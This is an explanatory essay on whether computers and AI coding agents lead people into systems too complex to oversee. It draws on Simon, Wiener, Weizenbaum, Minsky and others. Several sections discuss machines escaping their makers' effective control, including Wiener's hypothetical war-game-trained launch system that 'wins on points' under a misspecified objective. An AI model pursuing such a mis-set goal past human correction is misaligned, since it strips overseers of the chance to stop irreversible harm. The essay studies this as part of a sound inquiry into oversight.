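# Whether computer tools lead users into complexity beyond their capacity to oversee

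## The question and the terms it needs

Computers let people work on problems too large for an unaided mind, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather or keeping the accounts of a large bank. Since the 1960s, some of the people who build computers have worried that users who can handle more may take on more, and may end up responsible for a system that nobody can understand or fix. Others in the field think the world was already too complicated for people before computers existed, and that computers are the best help people have had with it. The disagreement is much older than today's AI, but software that writes software has made it a practical matter.

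Suppose a developer asks an AI agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor) to add refunds to a shop's billing program. Half an hour later, the agent returns two thousand lines of new code, and the program passes all its tests. The developer must accept or reject the change. Reading the code carefully could take the rest of the day or longer. The tests are evidence that the program works, but only in the cases someone thought to test.

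### Four claims that come apart

The question of whether tools have led the developer into too much complexity combines four claims. Extension is the claim that tools let people handle more complexity than they could without them. Inducement is the claim that people then take on more complexity than they otherwise would. Shortfall is the claim that what they take on exceeds what they can oversee. Harm is the claim that the shortfall causes damage that matters.

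Any of these can be false while others are true. If the developer finishes the refunds early and goes home, the agent has extended what one person can do without inducing them to take on more. If the developer promises the shop refunds in nine currencies because the agent makes them easy to write, that is inducement. There is still no shortfall as long as a simple daily check catches every wrong payment before it leaves the bank. A shortfall may also do little or no harm, for example when the code is hard to understand but belongs to a prototype that will soon be thrown away.

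Inducement is probably the hardest to establish, because it rests on a comparison with what people would have done without the tool. Computers and complicated institutions have grown up together, so it is unclear which drove the other. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis, Rosenberg (1980) noted that people usually justify computers by the complexity of modern society, with all its information to process and connections to track. By that reasoning, a tax office buys a computer because the tax code has become unmanageable. Legislators might also write an unmanageable tax code because they know the office has a computer, and both explanations could be true of the same office.

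People were in charge of things beyond their grasp long before computers, so a shortfall today does not prove that tools caused it. A tool may increase both the load people take on and their capacity to oversee it, and the shortfall widens only where the load grows faster.

### Bounded rationality

All four claims assume some limit on what a person can handle. The standard account of that limit comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 as shorthand for a proposal to replace the "economic man" of textbooks. Economic man knows every option, foresees every consequence and can calculate which option is best, whereas real people decide within tight limits of attention, memory, time and computing ability. Simon's later dictionary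 article, also titled *Bounded Rationality*, groups these limits into two kinds, limits of knowledge and limits of computational capacity.

In a passage from *Models of Man* (1957) that the reference site Philopedia reproduces, Simon wrote that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is "very small" compared with the size of the problems people would have to solve to act with full rationality in the real world. He considered the capacity too small even for a reasonable approximation of such rationality.

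Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, discussed a puzzle that illustrates the difference. In the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, the solver must replace each letter with a different digit to make the addition correct. Given that D is 5, there are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. A machine that tried ten a second, which is very slow for a computer, would try them all in about ten hours. (Simon's printed figure is one hour, evidently a slip.) A person who spent a minute on each would need nearly three years of forty-hour weeks, and would lose track long before finishing.

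Yet people solve it, because they deduce digits from the columns instead of searching like that. Since D is 5, the right-hand column makes T equal to 0. The second column from the left is O + E = O, which can hold only if E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E must be 9. A few more such steps leave six assignments to try. People who attempted the puzzle struggled mostly with short-term memory. They forgot which digits they had already assigned and which assumptions lay behind the assignments.

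A good method can make a large problem small enough for a person to solve. A fast computer can also produce the answer while its user learns nothing about how to find it. Even so, anyone with a pencil can confirm the answer, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, in half a minute. Much of the argument about computers and complexity depends on how many real problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check.

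Simon gave the classic estimate of short-term memory as about seven items, though he noted that later work defined the limit as whatever a person can rehearse in about two seconds. Moving one new item into long-term memory takes about eight seconds, a figure he considered accurate only to within perhaps a factor of two. An item here is a chunk, meaning the largest unit that the person already finds familiar. The letters QUV make three chunks for an English reader, while the word CAT makes one. If every line of the agent's code were a single chunk, memorising two thousand lines would take almost four and a half hours. Reviewers don't memorise code line by line, and an experienced one may recognise thirty lines at a glance as a standard way of reading a file, so code that one developer can manage may overwhelm another.

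People with limited minds satisfice, which is Simon's word for setting a standard and taking an option that meets it instead of looking for the best one. He called the standard an aspiration level. When no option meets it, people search for new ones, and the standard gradually falls until one does. A developer who treats passing tests as a substitute for checking the code is satisficing, and may be right to do so. The worry is how far the standard falls when work arrives faster than anyone can check it.

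### Complexity and abstraction

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) roughly defined a complex system as one with "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". Even someone who knows all the parts and the laws by which they affect one another cannot easily work out what the whole will do. For the present question, the useful measure of complexity is how many parts and interactions a person must take into account to predict or correct the system.

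Size alone is a poor guide to complexity. Ten thousand lines that each print one address label are simple, while fifty lines that let two programs change the same bank balance at the same moment can confuse a good engineer for a week. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and a hundred parts can form 4,950, so a system with ten times the parts may have over a hundred times as many pairs that might matter.

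Abstraction saves people from this arithmetic by letting them use a part through a short description of what it does, without knowing how it does it. A programmer who calls a sorting routine only needs to know that it puts a list in order. Science also depends on abstraction. Simon pointed out that chemists knew a great deal about molecules before anyone had a theory of atoms, and that this was lucky, since otherwise the safety of bridges might depend on the latest theory of elementary particles. He remarked that careful scientists "usually get away with" treating a complex object as a single unit, as an astronomer may do with a star.

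Abstraction is safe as long as the hidden parts affect everything else only in the ways the description covers. Simon thought that many complex systems consist of layers of fairly separate subsystems, and that this structure is a large part of why people can understand them at all. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that in a non-linear system a small difference at the start can produce a large difference in the outcome, which makes it doubtful that anyone can separate what each subsystem contributes. Software has more ordinary versions of the problem. For example, the sorting routine may need more memory than the machine has, and the programmer then has to learn how it works.

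Abstraction therefore reduces the number of things a person must think about without making the whole any simpler. The developer with the two thousand lines relies on it by treating the request "add refunds" as a short description of everything the agent wrote. That description is less reliable than the one for an established sorting routine, because thousands of programmers have used the routine and found where its description fails, while the refund code has so far been run only in tests.

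### Comprehension and oversight

Comprehension means being able to explain why a system behaves as it does and to predict what a change will do. Oversight means being able to notice that a system is going wrong and to correct or stop it in time. The two often go together, and people who talk about "control" often don't distinguish them.

A passenger can oversee a lift with almost no understanding of how it works. Hardly any passenger can explain the motor, the brake or the program that decides which floor comes next. But if the doors start to close on someone's arm, anyone inside can see it and press the button that opens them, and if the lift has a stop switch, anyone can halt the car. This works because the fault is visible, the control is within reach, and a stationary lift is a fairly safe place to be. If any of these conditions is missing, the passenger's oversight is no longer enough.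 A worn cable gives no sign inside the car, so the building has to employ an inspector who knows what a worn cable looks like. On an aircraft, a passenger could not sensibly press a stop button, because stopping in flight is not safe.

Rosenberg gave a less everyday example, MACSYMA, a very large program for solving calculus problems. Most of its users knew nothing about its code, but they knew the mathematics, which is well defined and undisputed, so they could in principle notice its mistakes. Preventing a mistake from recurring required someone who understood the code. Oversight here involves both noticing and correcting mistakes, and correcting them takes much more understanding, unless switching the program off is enough.

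### Incomprehensible to whom?

Whether a computer system is incomprehensible therefore depends on who is using it, what for, and by what standard. As Rosenberg put it, incomprehensibility is not a property of a system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who book seats on it all day but incomprehensible to the analysts who have to modify it. The same person can also be confident enough to use a system but too unsure of it to risk changing it.

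Four kinds of people have a stake in such a system, and they need different things from it. The builder designs and changes it, and so needs comprehension of at least the part that is about to change. The user needs to get work done with it and to recognise a wrong result; for the booking clerk, a sound grasp of flights and fares may be enough. The operator is on duty and must step in when something fails. This is often the hardest position, because the operator may have minutes to work out what is happening, in conditions the builder did not foresee. The public, here the travellers, depend on the result but cannot inspect or correct the system. They are protected by what the other three can do and by being able to hold somebody responsible afterwards.

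The standard of reliability also depends on the stakes. Rosenberg observed that a system reliable enough for academic work may not be reliable enough to direct air traffic. Neither the clerk's comfort nor the analyst's confusion is enough to establish whether the traveller is safe.

AI agents blur these positions. The developer with the refund code is responsible for it as a builder, but at first understands it more like a user. If refunds start going to the wrong customers, the same developer may also have to act as its operator.

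Hardly anyone in the dispute denies extension. Those who see computers chiefly as an aid to thought expect oversight to improve along with everything else, and they regard any shortfall as a fault in the tools that better tools can fix. On the other side, Rosenberg and Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who supervised Rosenberg's thesis, held that people had come to depend on systems they could only take on trust. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie was more concerned with how machines reason. People can follow a machine's reasoning only within a certain range of memory use and calculation, which he called the human window, and he wanted designers to keep machines inside it. A further view is that oversight does not require understanding, so showing that a system is incomprehensible shows little about whether anyone can control it. Part of this disagreement is about a factual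 question, whether people use better tools to do the same work more safely or to do more of it. Experiments on AI-written code have begun to measure how well developers understand the code they accept. The rest of the disagreement is about how many systems are like the lift, which has noticeable faults and a button that works, and how many are like the worn cable.

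## The view that computers extend what people can manage

Around 1960 a computer was usually in another room. People worked out a problem in advance, handed it over as a program and came back for the printout. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed that a person and a computer should work through a problem together, minute by minute. Licklider, who later directed government funding for interactive computing, wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them, and to help with decisions that could not wait a week for a program.

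### More time to think

Licklider's evidence came from trying to record how he spent his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. Once the figures were comparable, he saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

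On that pattern, a forty-hour week contains six hours of thought, and a machine that took over the clerical work could multiply those hours. In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, suggest hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. People would also deal with very unlikely situations, which he thought were together too common to neglect. For example, a plant with a thousand possible faults, each with a one in ten thousand chance on a given day, will have at least one fault on nearly one day in ten.

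He distinguished this partnership from the large control systems of his time, in which the operators mostly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He expected the partnership to last only until machines outdid the brain at most things, which he thought might take "10 or 500" years. His scheme works only as long as people can judge the machine's contributions.

Licklider reports in the paper that his choice of what to attempt had depended to an "embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. He meant this as a reason to get rid of the clerical work. But a researcher freed from that work will probably start projects he would once have avoided, so the computer would change what he takes on as well as how quickly he finishes it.

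### Problems that were already there

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, wrote in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that population and production were growing fast, but that the complexity of human problems was growing "still faster". Solutions were also becoming more urgent, he wrote, because human activity was increasing and becoming more global. If he was right, computers were a response to complexity that they had not created.

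He offered this as a premise, without figures. It is plausible for 1962, when computers were still too rare to have caused most of the complexity he had in mind, but it isn't evidence of what happened after computers became common in offices.

Engelbart defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and find solutions. He expected people to gain a useful understanding of situations that had previously been too complex for them. In his account, the mind moves only in small steps, and people solve large problems by organising many of these steps into a larger process. Tools, language, methods of working and training all help them do this. Someone writing a memo relies on all of them, from the pencil strokes that make a letter to the habit of planning before drafting. Engelbart wanted to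 redesign these aids together around the computer, and he treated the trained person and the equipment as a single system.

His main illustration was an imaginary architect designing a building on a steep hillside, with a road above it. The architect works at a screen about three feet across, adding walls and floors and viewing the building from any angle. When he checks whether sunlight reflected from the windows could blind drivers, the computer finds that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He then has it combine the daily movements of everyone who will use the building to find where they will get in one another's way.

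This example strongly supports Engelbart's view, because an architect with a drawing board could easily miss how the window, the sun and the road interact. The tool directly improves oversight here because the architect thought to ask about glare. A computer that only answers questions would not have helped an architect who had forgotten the road.

Engelbart also described a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. Because this would make revising easier, he expected its users to follow more complicated trains of thought and adopt more complex procedures, which would let them devise even more complex ones. He was recommending the tools and thought this was a benefit, but his account is also a clear early statement of inducement.

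Engelbart wanted equipment that rewarded people for becoming skilled with it. Macroresilience's blog essay *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* objects on economic grounds that employers pay for the performance of the whole system, and often get it more cheaply by making the machine smarter and the job easier. The blogger had worked in the derivatives businesses of investment banks and had watched them put as much knowledge of pricing and trading as possible into the software. Such a bank can handle more complicated contracts than before, while each trader understands less about them. The software extends what the firm can manage but doesn't augment the trader in the way Engelbart meant.

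### Parts that people can understand one at a time

Engelbart's small steps are enough only if a large problem can be divided into small ones. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon explained when this is possible, using the example of a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

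Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Over a short period, each part behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over a long period, the others affect it only through some total or average, such as the temperature of the room next door. More exactly, the system is nearly decomposable if the cubicles fall into groups so that heat flows at high rates between cubicles in the same group and at rates below some small number, ε, between cubicles in different groups. For a building with a hundred rooms of ten cubicles each, an observer needs a thousand thermometers at the start and only a hundred a few hours later.

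Simon acknowledged that very few imaginable systems have this property, but he found it in molecules, companies and whole economies. He explained why with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of 1,000 parts and have to stop work when a customer telephones. Tempus assembles each watch in a single job, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds ten parts into a stable sub-assembly, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. This makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small jobs of ten steps each, and a call ruins only the one he is working on.

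Let p be the chance of an interruption at each step, and S(n) the average number of steps needed to put n parts together. To reach n parts, a watchmaker has to reach n − 1 and then add one more without an interruption. That last addition takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and every try requires the earlier parts to be in place again. So S(n) = (S(n − 1) + 1)/(1 − p). Starting from S(0) = 0, this gives

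S(n) = ((1 − p)^−n − 1)/p

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each job and 1,174 for the whole watch. At one step a minute and eight hours a day, Hora finishes in two and a half days and Tempus in about nineteen years.

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for an MIT course on computer systems, gives the correct ratio as 1,973. Saltzer explains that Simon assumed Tempus loses 20 times as much work as Hora, because an interruption sets Tempus back about 100 steps and Hora about five. But Hora completes all ten steps in about nine of ten attempts, so the average attempt takes about 9.6 steps rather than five. Correcting this roughly halves Simon's estimate.

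The advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings, as the same formula shows:

| Chance of interruption at each step | Steps in one piece | Steps with sub-assemblies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | about 1,720 | about 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | about 2,316,000 | about 1,174 | about 1,970 |
| 2% | about 30 billion | about 1,240 | about 24 million |

Hora's method is slightly slower when interruptions are rare, because it involves extra assembly, but it becomes indispensable as they become more common. Simon did not take the numbers literally. He concluded that complex things arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, which is why so many existing complex things are made up of layers.

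Simon applied the same idea to problem solving, where a partial result that someone can recognise as progress serves as the sub-assembly. The interruption could then be a lapse of memory, as when people solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT lost track of their digits. A computer that stores each finished piece gives a forgetful person some of Hora's advantage. However, the watchmakers show only that someone can build a layered system quickly. The claim that people can also understand it depends on its parts interacting only weakly with one another.

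### Saving attention

Even a well-divided system can overwhelm people if every part reports everything to them. Simon took up this problem in a 1971 talk, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", arguing that information uses up its recipients' attention, so a wealth of information makes attention scarce. He added that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and he urged his friends to count their reading time in the price of the *New York Times* (extracts reprinted by Conversable Economist, 2015).

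Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind in printing incoming dispatches when world events were lively. The office replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the staff could read that much more.

Simon proposed a criterion for avoiding such mistakes. A computer or a new department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it produces. He described such a system as one that "listens and thinks more than it speaks". The blog post *Information and Attention* quotes his two ways of achieving this. The system can store information that other people would otherwise have to take in, or condense its input into something that takes fewer hours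 to read. Designers usually began with how much information a system could supply, but Simon thought they should begin with how much it could keep away from people.

By this criterion, the same AI agent can help with one task and be a burden in another. An agent that reads ten thousand lines of error logs and returns the line that explains a failed payment saves the developer's attention. If the same agent responds to "add refunds" with two thousand lines of code, it gives the developer more to read, unless someone can check the result without reading it all.

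A system must meet the criterion to save attention, but one that meets it may still make oversight worse. Suppose a bank's monitoring program receives 10,000 warnings a day and passes 20 on to staff. At half a minute per warning, the staff spend ten minutes reading instead of 83 hours. But if the only warning of a real fraud was among the other 9,980, they will miss the fraud.

Caulfield also recounts related difficulties raised by two other speakers at the 1971 session. The political scientist Karl Deutsch argued that paying attention involves a series of operations, from noticing that something does not fit to interpreting it, responding and learning from the result. These operations need memory, and he wanted organisations to keep some duplication so that one bottleneck could not eliminate important information. The economist Martin Shubik pointed out that more detail is no protection.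 Unwary shareholders can be easier to swindle when they receive a full set of accounts with footnotes they do not understand.

### Understanding shared across a group

Large systems usually have many people looking after them. Storey (2026), a software researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, argues in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that a software team needs to share enough understanding to coordinate its work and make changes safely. She says software development has never required anyone to understand an entire system, and cites case studies from 1988 in which no single developer did. She also draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which treats thinking as something that people and their tools do together.

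The computer itself is a good example, which Engelbart used in 1962. A programmer can explain how a large program breaks down into basic machine commands. The machine's designer can explain how its units carry out those commands, a logic designer how simple switching circuits make up the units, and a circuit engineer how transistors make up the circuits. Physicists can explain what happens below that, down to a level that nobody can explain. Each specialist relies on abstraction, and the computer works although hardly anyone could give all of these explanations.

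Saltzer described a similar arrangement for naming computers on the internet. No central office could think up unique names for 450 million machines, so someone created "edu" and let another person manage the names within it. That person created "mit" and left the next level to the university's network group, which created "lcs" for one laboratory. Somebody in the laboratory can then name a machine "ginger" and need only check the laboratory's own list to know that ginger.lcs.mit.edu is unique.

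With these arrangements, a group can oversee a modern system even if, as some complain, no individual understands it. Besides having a specialist for every part, the group needs members who know who knows what, and some of them have to understand how the parts fit together. Storey considers it a warning sign when team members lose track of who understands what, or when only one or two people really understand the system.

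### When the parts turn out to be connected

The case for managing complexity in pieces assumes that the pieces stay nearly independent and that somebody understands each one. An example in Simon's paper shows how much depends on independence. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs, on average, about fifty billion billion attempts. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts.

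If two of the ten dials are secretly linked, so that they click only when both are right, the thief needs about 400 attempts for the other eight and about 5,000 for the linked pair. The total is nearly eleven times as many as before. If five dials are linked, the expected number is about five billion. A few hidden connections can make the problem unmanageable even while most of the lock still behaves as the thief expects.

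With the linked dials, the silence at least reveals the connection. Connections in software may give no such sign. Suppose the new refund code in the shop's billing program marks an order as "cancelled" whenever it returns money. Years earlier, another developer wrote a privacy routine that deletes the delivery address from every cancelled order. When a customer buys three items and gets a refund for one, the shop loses the address it needs to send the other two. Both pieces of code work as described and pass their tests. The developer who understands refunds and the one who understands privacy could each inspect their own part and find nothing wrong, because the fault is that "cancelled" has a different meaning in each part.

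Software designers try to prevent such faults by information hiding, a rule that no part of a program may depend on another part's internal decisions. The watchmaker argument is less reassuring about software than about nature, because it concerns forms that have survived. Saltzer noted that new computer systems come straight from their designers' heads and may not have had time to evolve. The early World Wide Web had no hierarchy. Saltzer also warned his students that the right way to divide a system may be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones, and that a division that suits present needs may adapt badly to new needs.

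Simon admitted that his evidence might be biased, because people may largely fail to observe or understand important systems that are complex but not layered. Working out how such systems behave would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He left open whether people understand the world because it is layered, or whether it looks layered because they miss the parts that are not, though he thought the first was "at least half the truth".

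The assumption that somebody understands each part can fail too, even with experts in charge. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon described experiments by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot and others, who showed chess players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. When the position came from a real game, masters replaced its 20 to 24 pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. When the experimenters arranged the same number of pieces at random, most of the masters' advantage disappeared. Their skill lay in recognising familiar relations among the pieces. If the same holds for engineers, an expert may understand a part built in an unfamiliar way little better than a novice does.

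Storey saw both assumptions fail in an entrepreneurship course where AI tools let student teams build software products quickly. By the eighth week one team had stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. This is a teacher's account of one team, with no comparison group, and student projects got into such trouble long before AI. But dividing the work among several people had not helped this team, because none of them understood how the parts fitted together.

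## The view that computers carry people past what they understand

Storey's students stopped understanding their program within eight weeks of starting it. Long before that, several people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had argued that the same would happen to armies, banks and governments on a much larger scale. The first was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

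### Correction that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked a belief he thought most people held, that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

Wiener's counterexample was a type of program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move on weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing and calculated from the record of past games which weights correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and often did not foresee the resulting tactics. Wiener wrote that such machines had escaped the "completely effective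 control" of their makers.

Nobody is hurt by losing at checkers. Wiener's reasons for expecting trouble elsewhere amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automatic programming deprives designers and operators of an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its results.
2. The machine works faster than people can recover that understanding. They may be able to work everything out in the end, but perhaps long after the machine has finished.
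3. To prevent a disaster, people need to know that one is coming, as well as having the means to stop the machine.
4. Some of the things machines do are irrevocable.

People may therefore fail to stop a machine in time, even though they built it and can switch it off. Wiener concluded that they had better be quite sure beforehand that they give it the purpose they really want.

He illustrated the need for information with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients can't stand, even though their muscles may be sound, because the body no longer senses its own position. His other example was a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid a wall. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who takes one second to react to a wall 25 metres away will hit it before braking, even if the brakes work.

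That driver may understand the car completely, so Wiener's conclusion can hold without a loss of understanding. The same is true of another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He could have avoided this by looking in the warehouse now and then, even if he knew nothing about the program.

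Understanding a machine matters more when its mistakes can't be seen until it is too late to correct them. Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's scoring differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points but destroy the country. The launch could be the first visible sign of the mistake, so somebody would have to find the mistake beforehand by examining how the machine chose its moves.

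### What the programmer put in

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program had become the standard example of machine learning, replied in *Science* that September. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who believed otherwise, he wrote, believed either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

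Samuel (1981) didn't change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He considered the fears largely unjustified and accused people who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings.

Whether Samuel was right depends on what "put in" means. He was right about causes, since what a program does follows from its instructions, its data, any random numbers it draws and the hardware it runs on, and Wiener had no need to deny this. But if "put in" means that the programmer knew or intended what would come out, Samuel was wrong, as work in his own field shows. A programmer can lose to his own checkers program because the procedure he wrote finds winning moves he did not foresee.

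Systems that learn from data have made this gap much wider. Anyone could read a checkers program's list of factors and see which had the largest weights. A modern language model has billions of weights, which a training process adjusts gradually using enormous quantities of text. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the data, but nobody writes the rules by which the model answers a question, and researchers can so far recover only some of those rules from the weights. One can still say that the model's behaviour derives from its makers' intentions, but that no longer guarantees that they know what it will do.

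According to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early machine learning, Samuel's contemporary, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, suggested in the 1950s that programs might develop actions their creators had neither programmed nor anticipated. He thought this would be useful for decisions about extraordinarily complex systems with poorly understood causes. But people would also find it hardest to tell whether a program was wrong about those decisions.

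Samuel's reply holds up better on responsibility. People chose the training data and decided to release the model, and they cannot shift the blame by claiming the machine has a will of its own.

### Programs with many authors

Wiener's machines surprised their designers because the machines learned. Weizenbaum (1972) argues in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that ordinary programs can get beyond everyone's understanding just by growing.

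Weizenbaum wrote that Dendral, which analysed chemical compounds, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theories, so a user could check a doubtful answer against the theory. But much of the software that governments and armed forces relied on, including systems for selecting targets in Vietnam, had no such theory. In his view, these systems were huge patchworks of programming techniques, put together until they worked. Teams spent years on them, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, makes the same point in a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs". In a passage quoted by Eurozine, he explains that he says teams "put together" these systems because he cannot always use the word "designed".

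He drew support from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and a colleague at MIT. Minsky (1967), *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, describes a program for the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. The program tried out moves and preferred those that made "progress", but the missionaries got eaten. Its programmer, Warren Teitelman, then typed in advice that, when there were missionaries on both banks, the program should reject any move that left unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on a bank.

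Teitelman could add this advice without knowing much about how or where the program measured progress. If a missionary still got eaten, the programmer could either study the whole program and fix it properly, or add another piece of advice. Minsky wrote that after enough half-understood patches a programmer loses track of the details and "begins to hope instead of know". He expected this problem to get worse once several people could work on one program from different terminals, each testing it on different examples. The program might improve while none of them understood all of it. He added that people who said a program only does what its programmer told it to do had overlooked that "there isn't any one programmer".

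Minsky was recommending programming as a way to work with half-formed ideas. He admitted that the patches might interact badly and that the result might be impossible to repair, but he also thought people needed computers because they can rarely foresee how all the parts of a process will interact. Rosenberg notes that Weizenbaum quoted the remarks in his 1976 book to support the opposite attitude. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's warning, on the same page, that society increasingly relied on systems that were meant to help people make decisions but had "surpassed the understanding of their users" and become indispensable.

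Minsky is good evidence that capable programmers could lose track of their own programs, since he had no wish to discredit them. However, he was writing about experimental programs in a laboratory, where a failure wastes an afternoon. Weizenbaum claimed in his 1972 article that armies were relying on programs in the same condition, but he described none of the military systems in any detail, so readers of the article have only his word for it.

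### Rules that nobody can state or change

Weizenbaum thought that when nobody understands a system, it makes decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly. He thought these rules also become "immune to change", because any substantial alteration is likely to stop the whole system working. His example was operating systems that nobody liked but too many people depended on.

He overstated how hard software is to change. Eurozine puts the Firefox browser at about ten million lines of code and Google's software at roughly two billion, and programmers alter both every day, in small steps, with automated tests that catch much of what they break. Replacing the basic design of an old system is far harder, and on that point his warning still fairly describes many banks and government offices.

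Weizenbaum's best-known claim is that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", since no human was responsible for the machine's output anymore. His father used to settle arguments by telling him "it is written". Weizenbaum could then read the text, imagine the person who wrote it, and agree or disagree. He wrote that the Pentagon's systems had, in a very real sense, no authors, so there was nobody to disagree with.

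If a bank's program refuses someone a loan, the manager can apologise and a court can make the bank pay compensation, so somebody can still be held responsible. But if nobody knows why the program refused, nobody can tell the customer whether the reason was a good one. Weizenbaum's argument is therefore strong when it says that the reasons for a decision can be lost, but weak when it suggests that nobody is left to blame. In the same article, he insisted that computer scientists are responsible for what they do and that people must stop believing that technology decides things by itself. Samuel also thought the fault lay with people, so the two were closer on this point than their tone suggests.

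The one accident he described has little to do with missing authors. On 11 September 1971, a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at the same moment, and somebody was evidently able to trace the cause. Their destruction is an example of Wiener's problem, because it was irrevocable and over before anyone could step in.

### What makes a system incomprehensible

Weizenbaum used "incomprehensible" without saying exactly what it meant, and his student Rosenberg tried to define it. Rosenberg made incomprehensibility relative to a system's use and the standard applied to it, and counted the people who design, maintain and use a system as part of it. Rosenberg's thesis is mostly about "functional incomprehensibility", which occurs when people cannot understand a system in relation to the problem they believe it is solving. This can happen even if every line of the code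 is clear.

Rosenberg's main case is the system that Bank of America built in the late 1960s. Its designers soon found that no set of rules fully governed banking. Staff had handled anything unusual case by case, taking the client's situation into account. The computer needed rules, so the designers had to write them, and the bank began to discourage personal decisions. After such a change, a clerk may depend on a program based on someone else's pieced-together theory of the clerk's job.

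The thesis traces incomprehensibility to three sources, including the process of programming and the unplanned evolution of systems. Deadlines and budgets reward getting a program to run more than documenting it, and managers give programmers narrow tasks and discourage them from asking what the whole is for. Systems then evolve through patches and staff changes until the team that maintains a program has little in common with the team that designed it.

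The remaining source is complexity, and here Rosenberg turned the usual defence of computers around by quoting people who favoured them. Edwin Paxson, who argued that serious military analysis was impossible without computers, remarked that as computing power had grown, so had "the complexity of the analyses it fosters". John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, praised the college's computerised accounts but acknowledged that they also produced a mass of information too complex for people to cope with unaided. These are early statements that computers induce complexity, made by men who had no reason to invent the effect. But they are only remarks, and neither man could know how complicated the analyses or the accounts would have become without computers.

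### Size or bad practice

Neither Rosenberg nor Weizenbaum thought that large programs must be incomprehensible. Rosenberg quotes Weizenbaum's view that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of "very robust theories". The standard example was MACSYMA, a calculus program that users could check against known mathematics. However, Eurozine observes that even a single line of code can be impenetrable.

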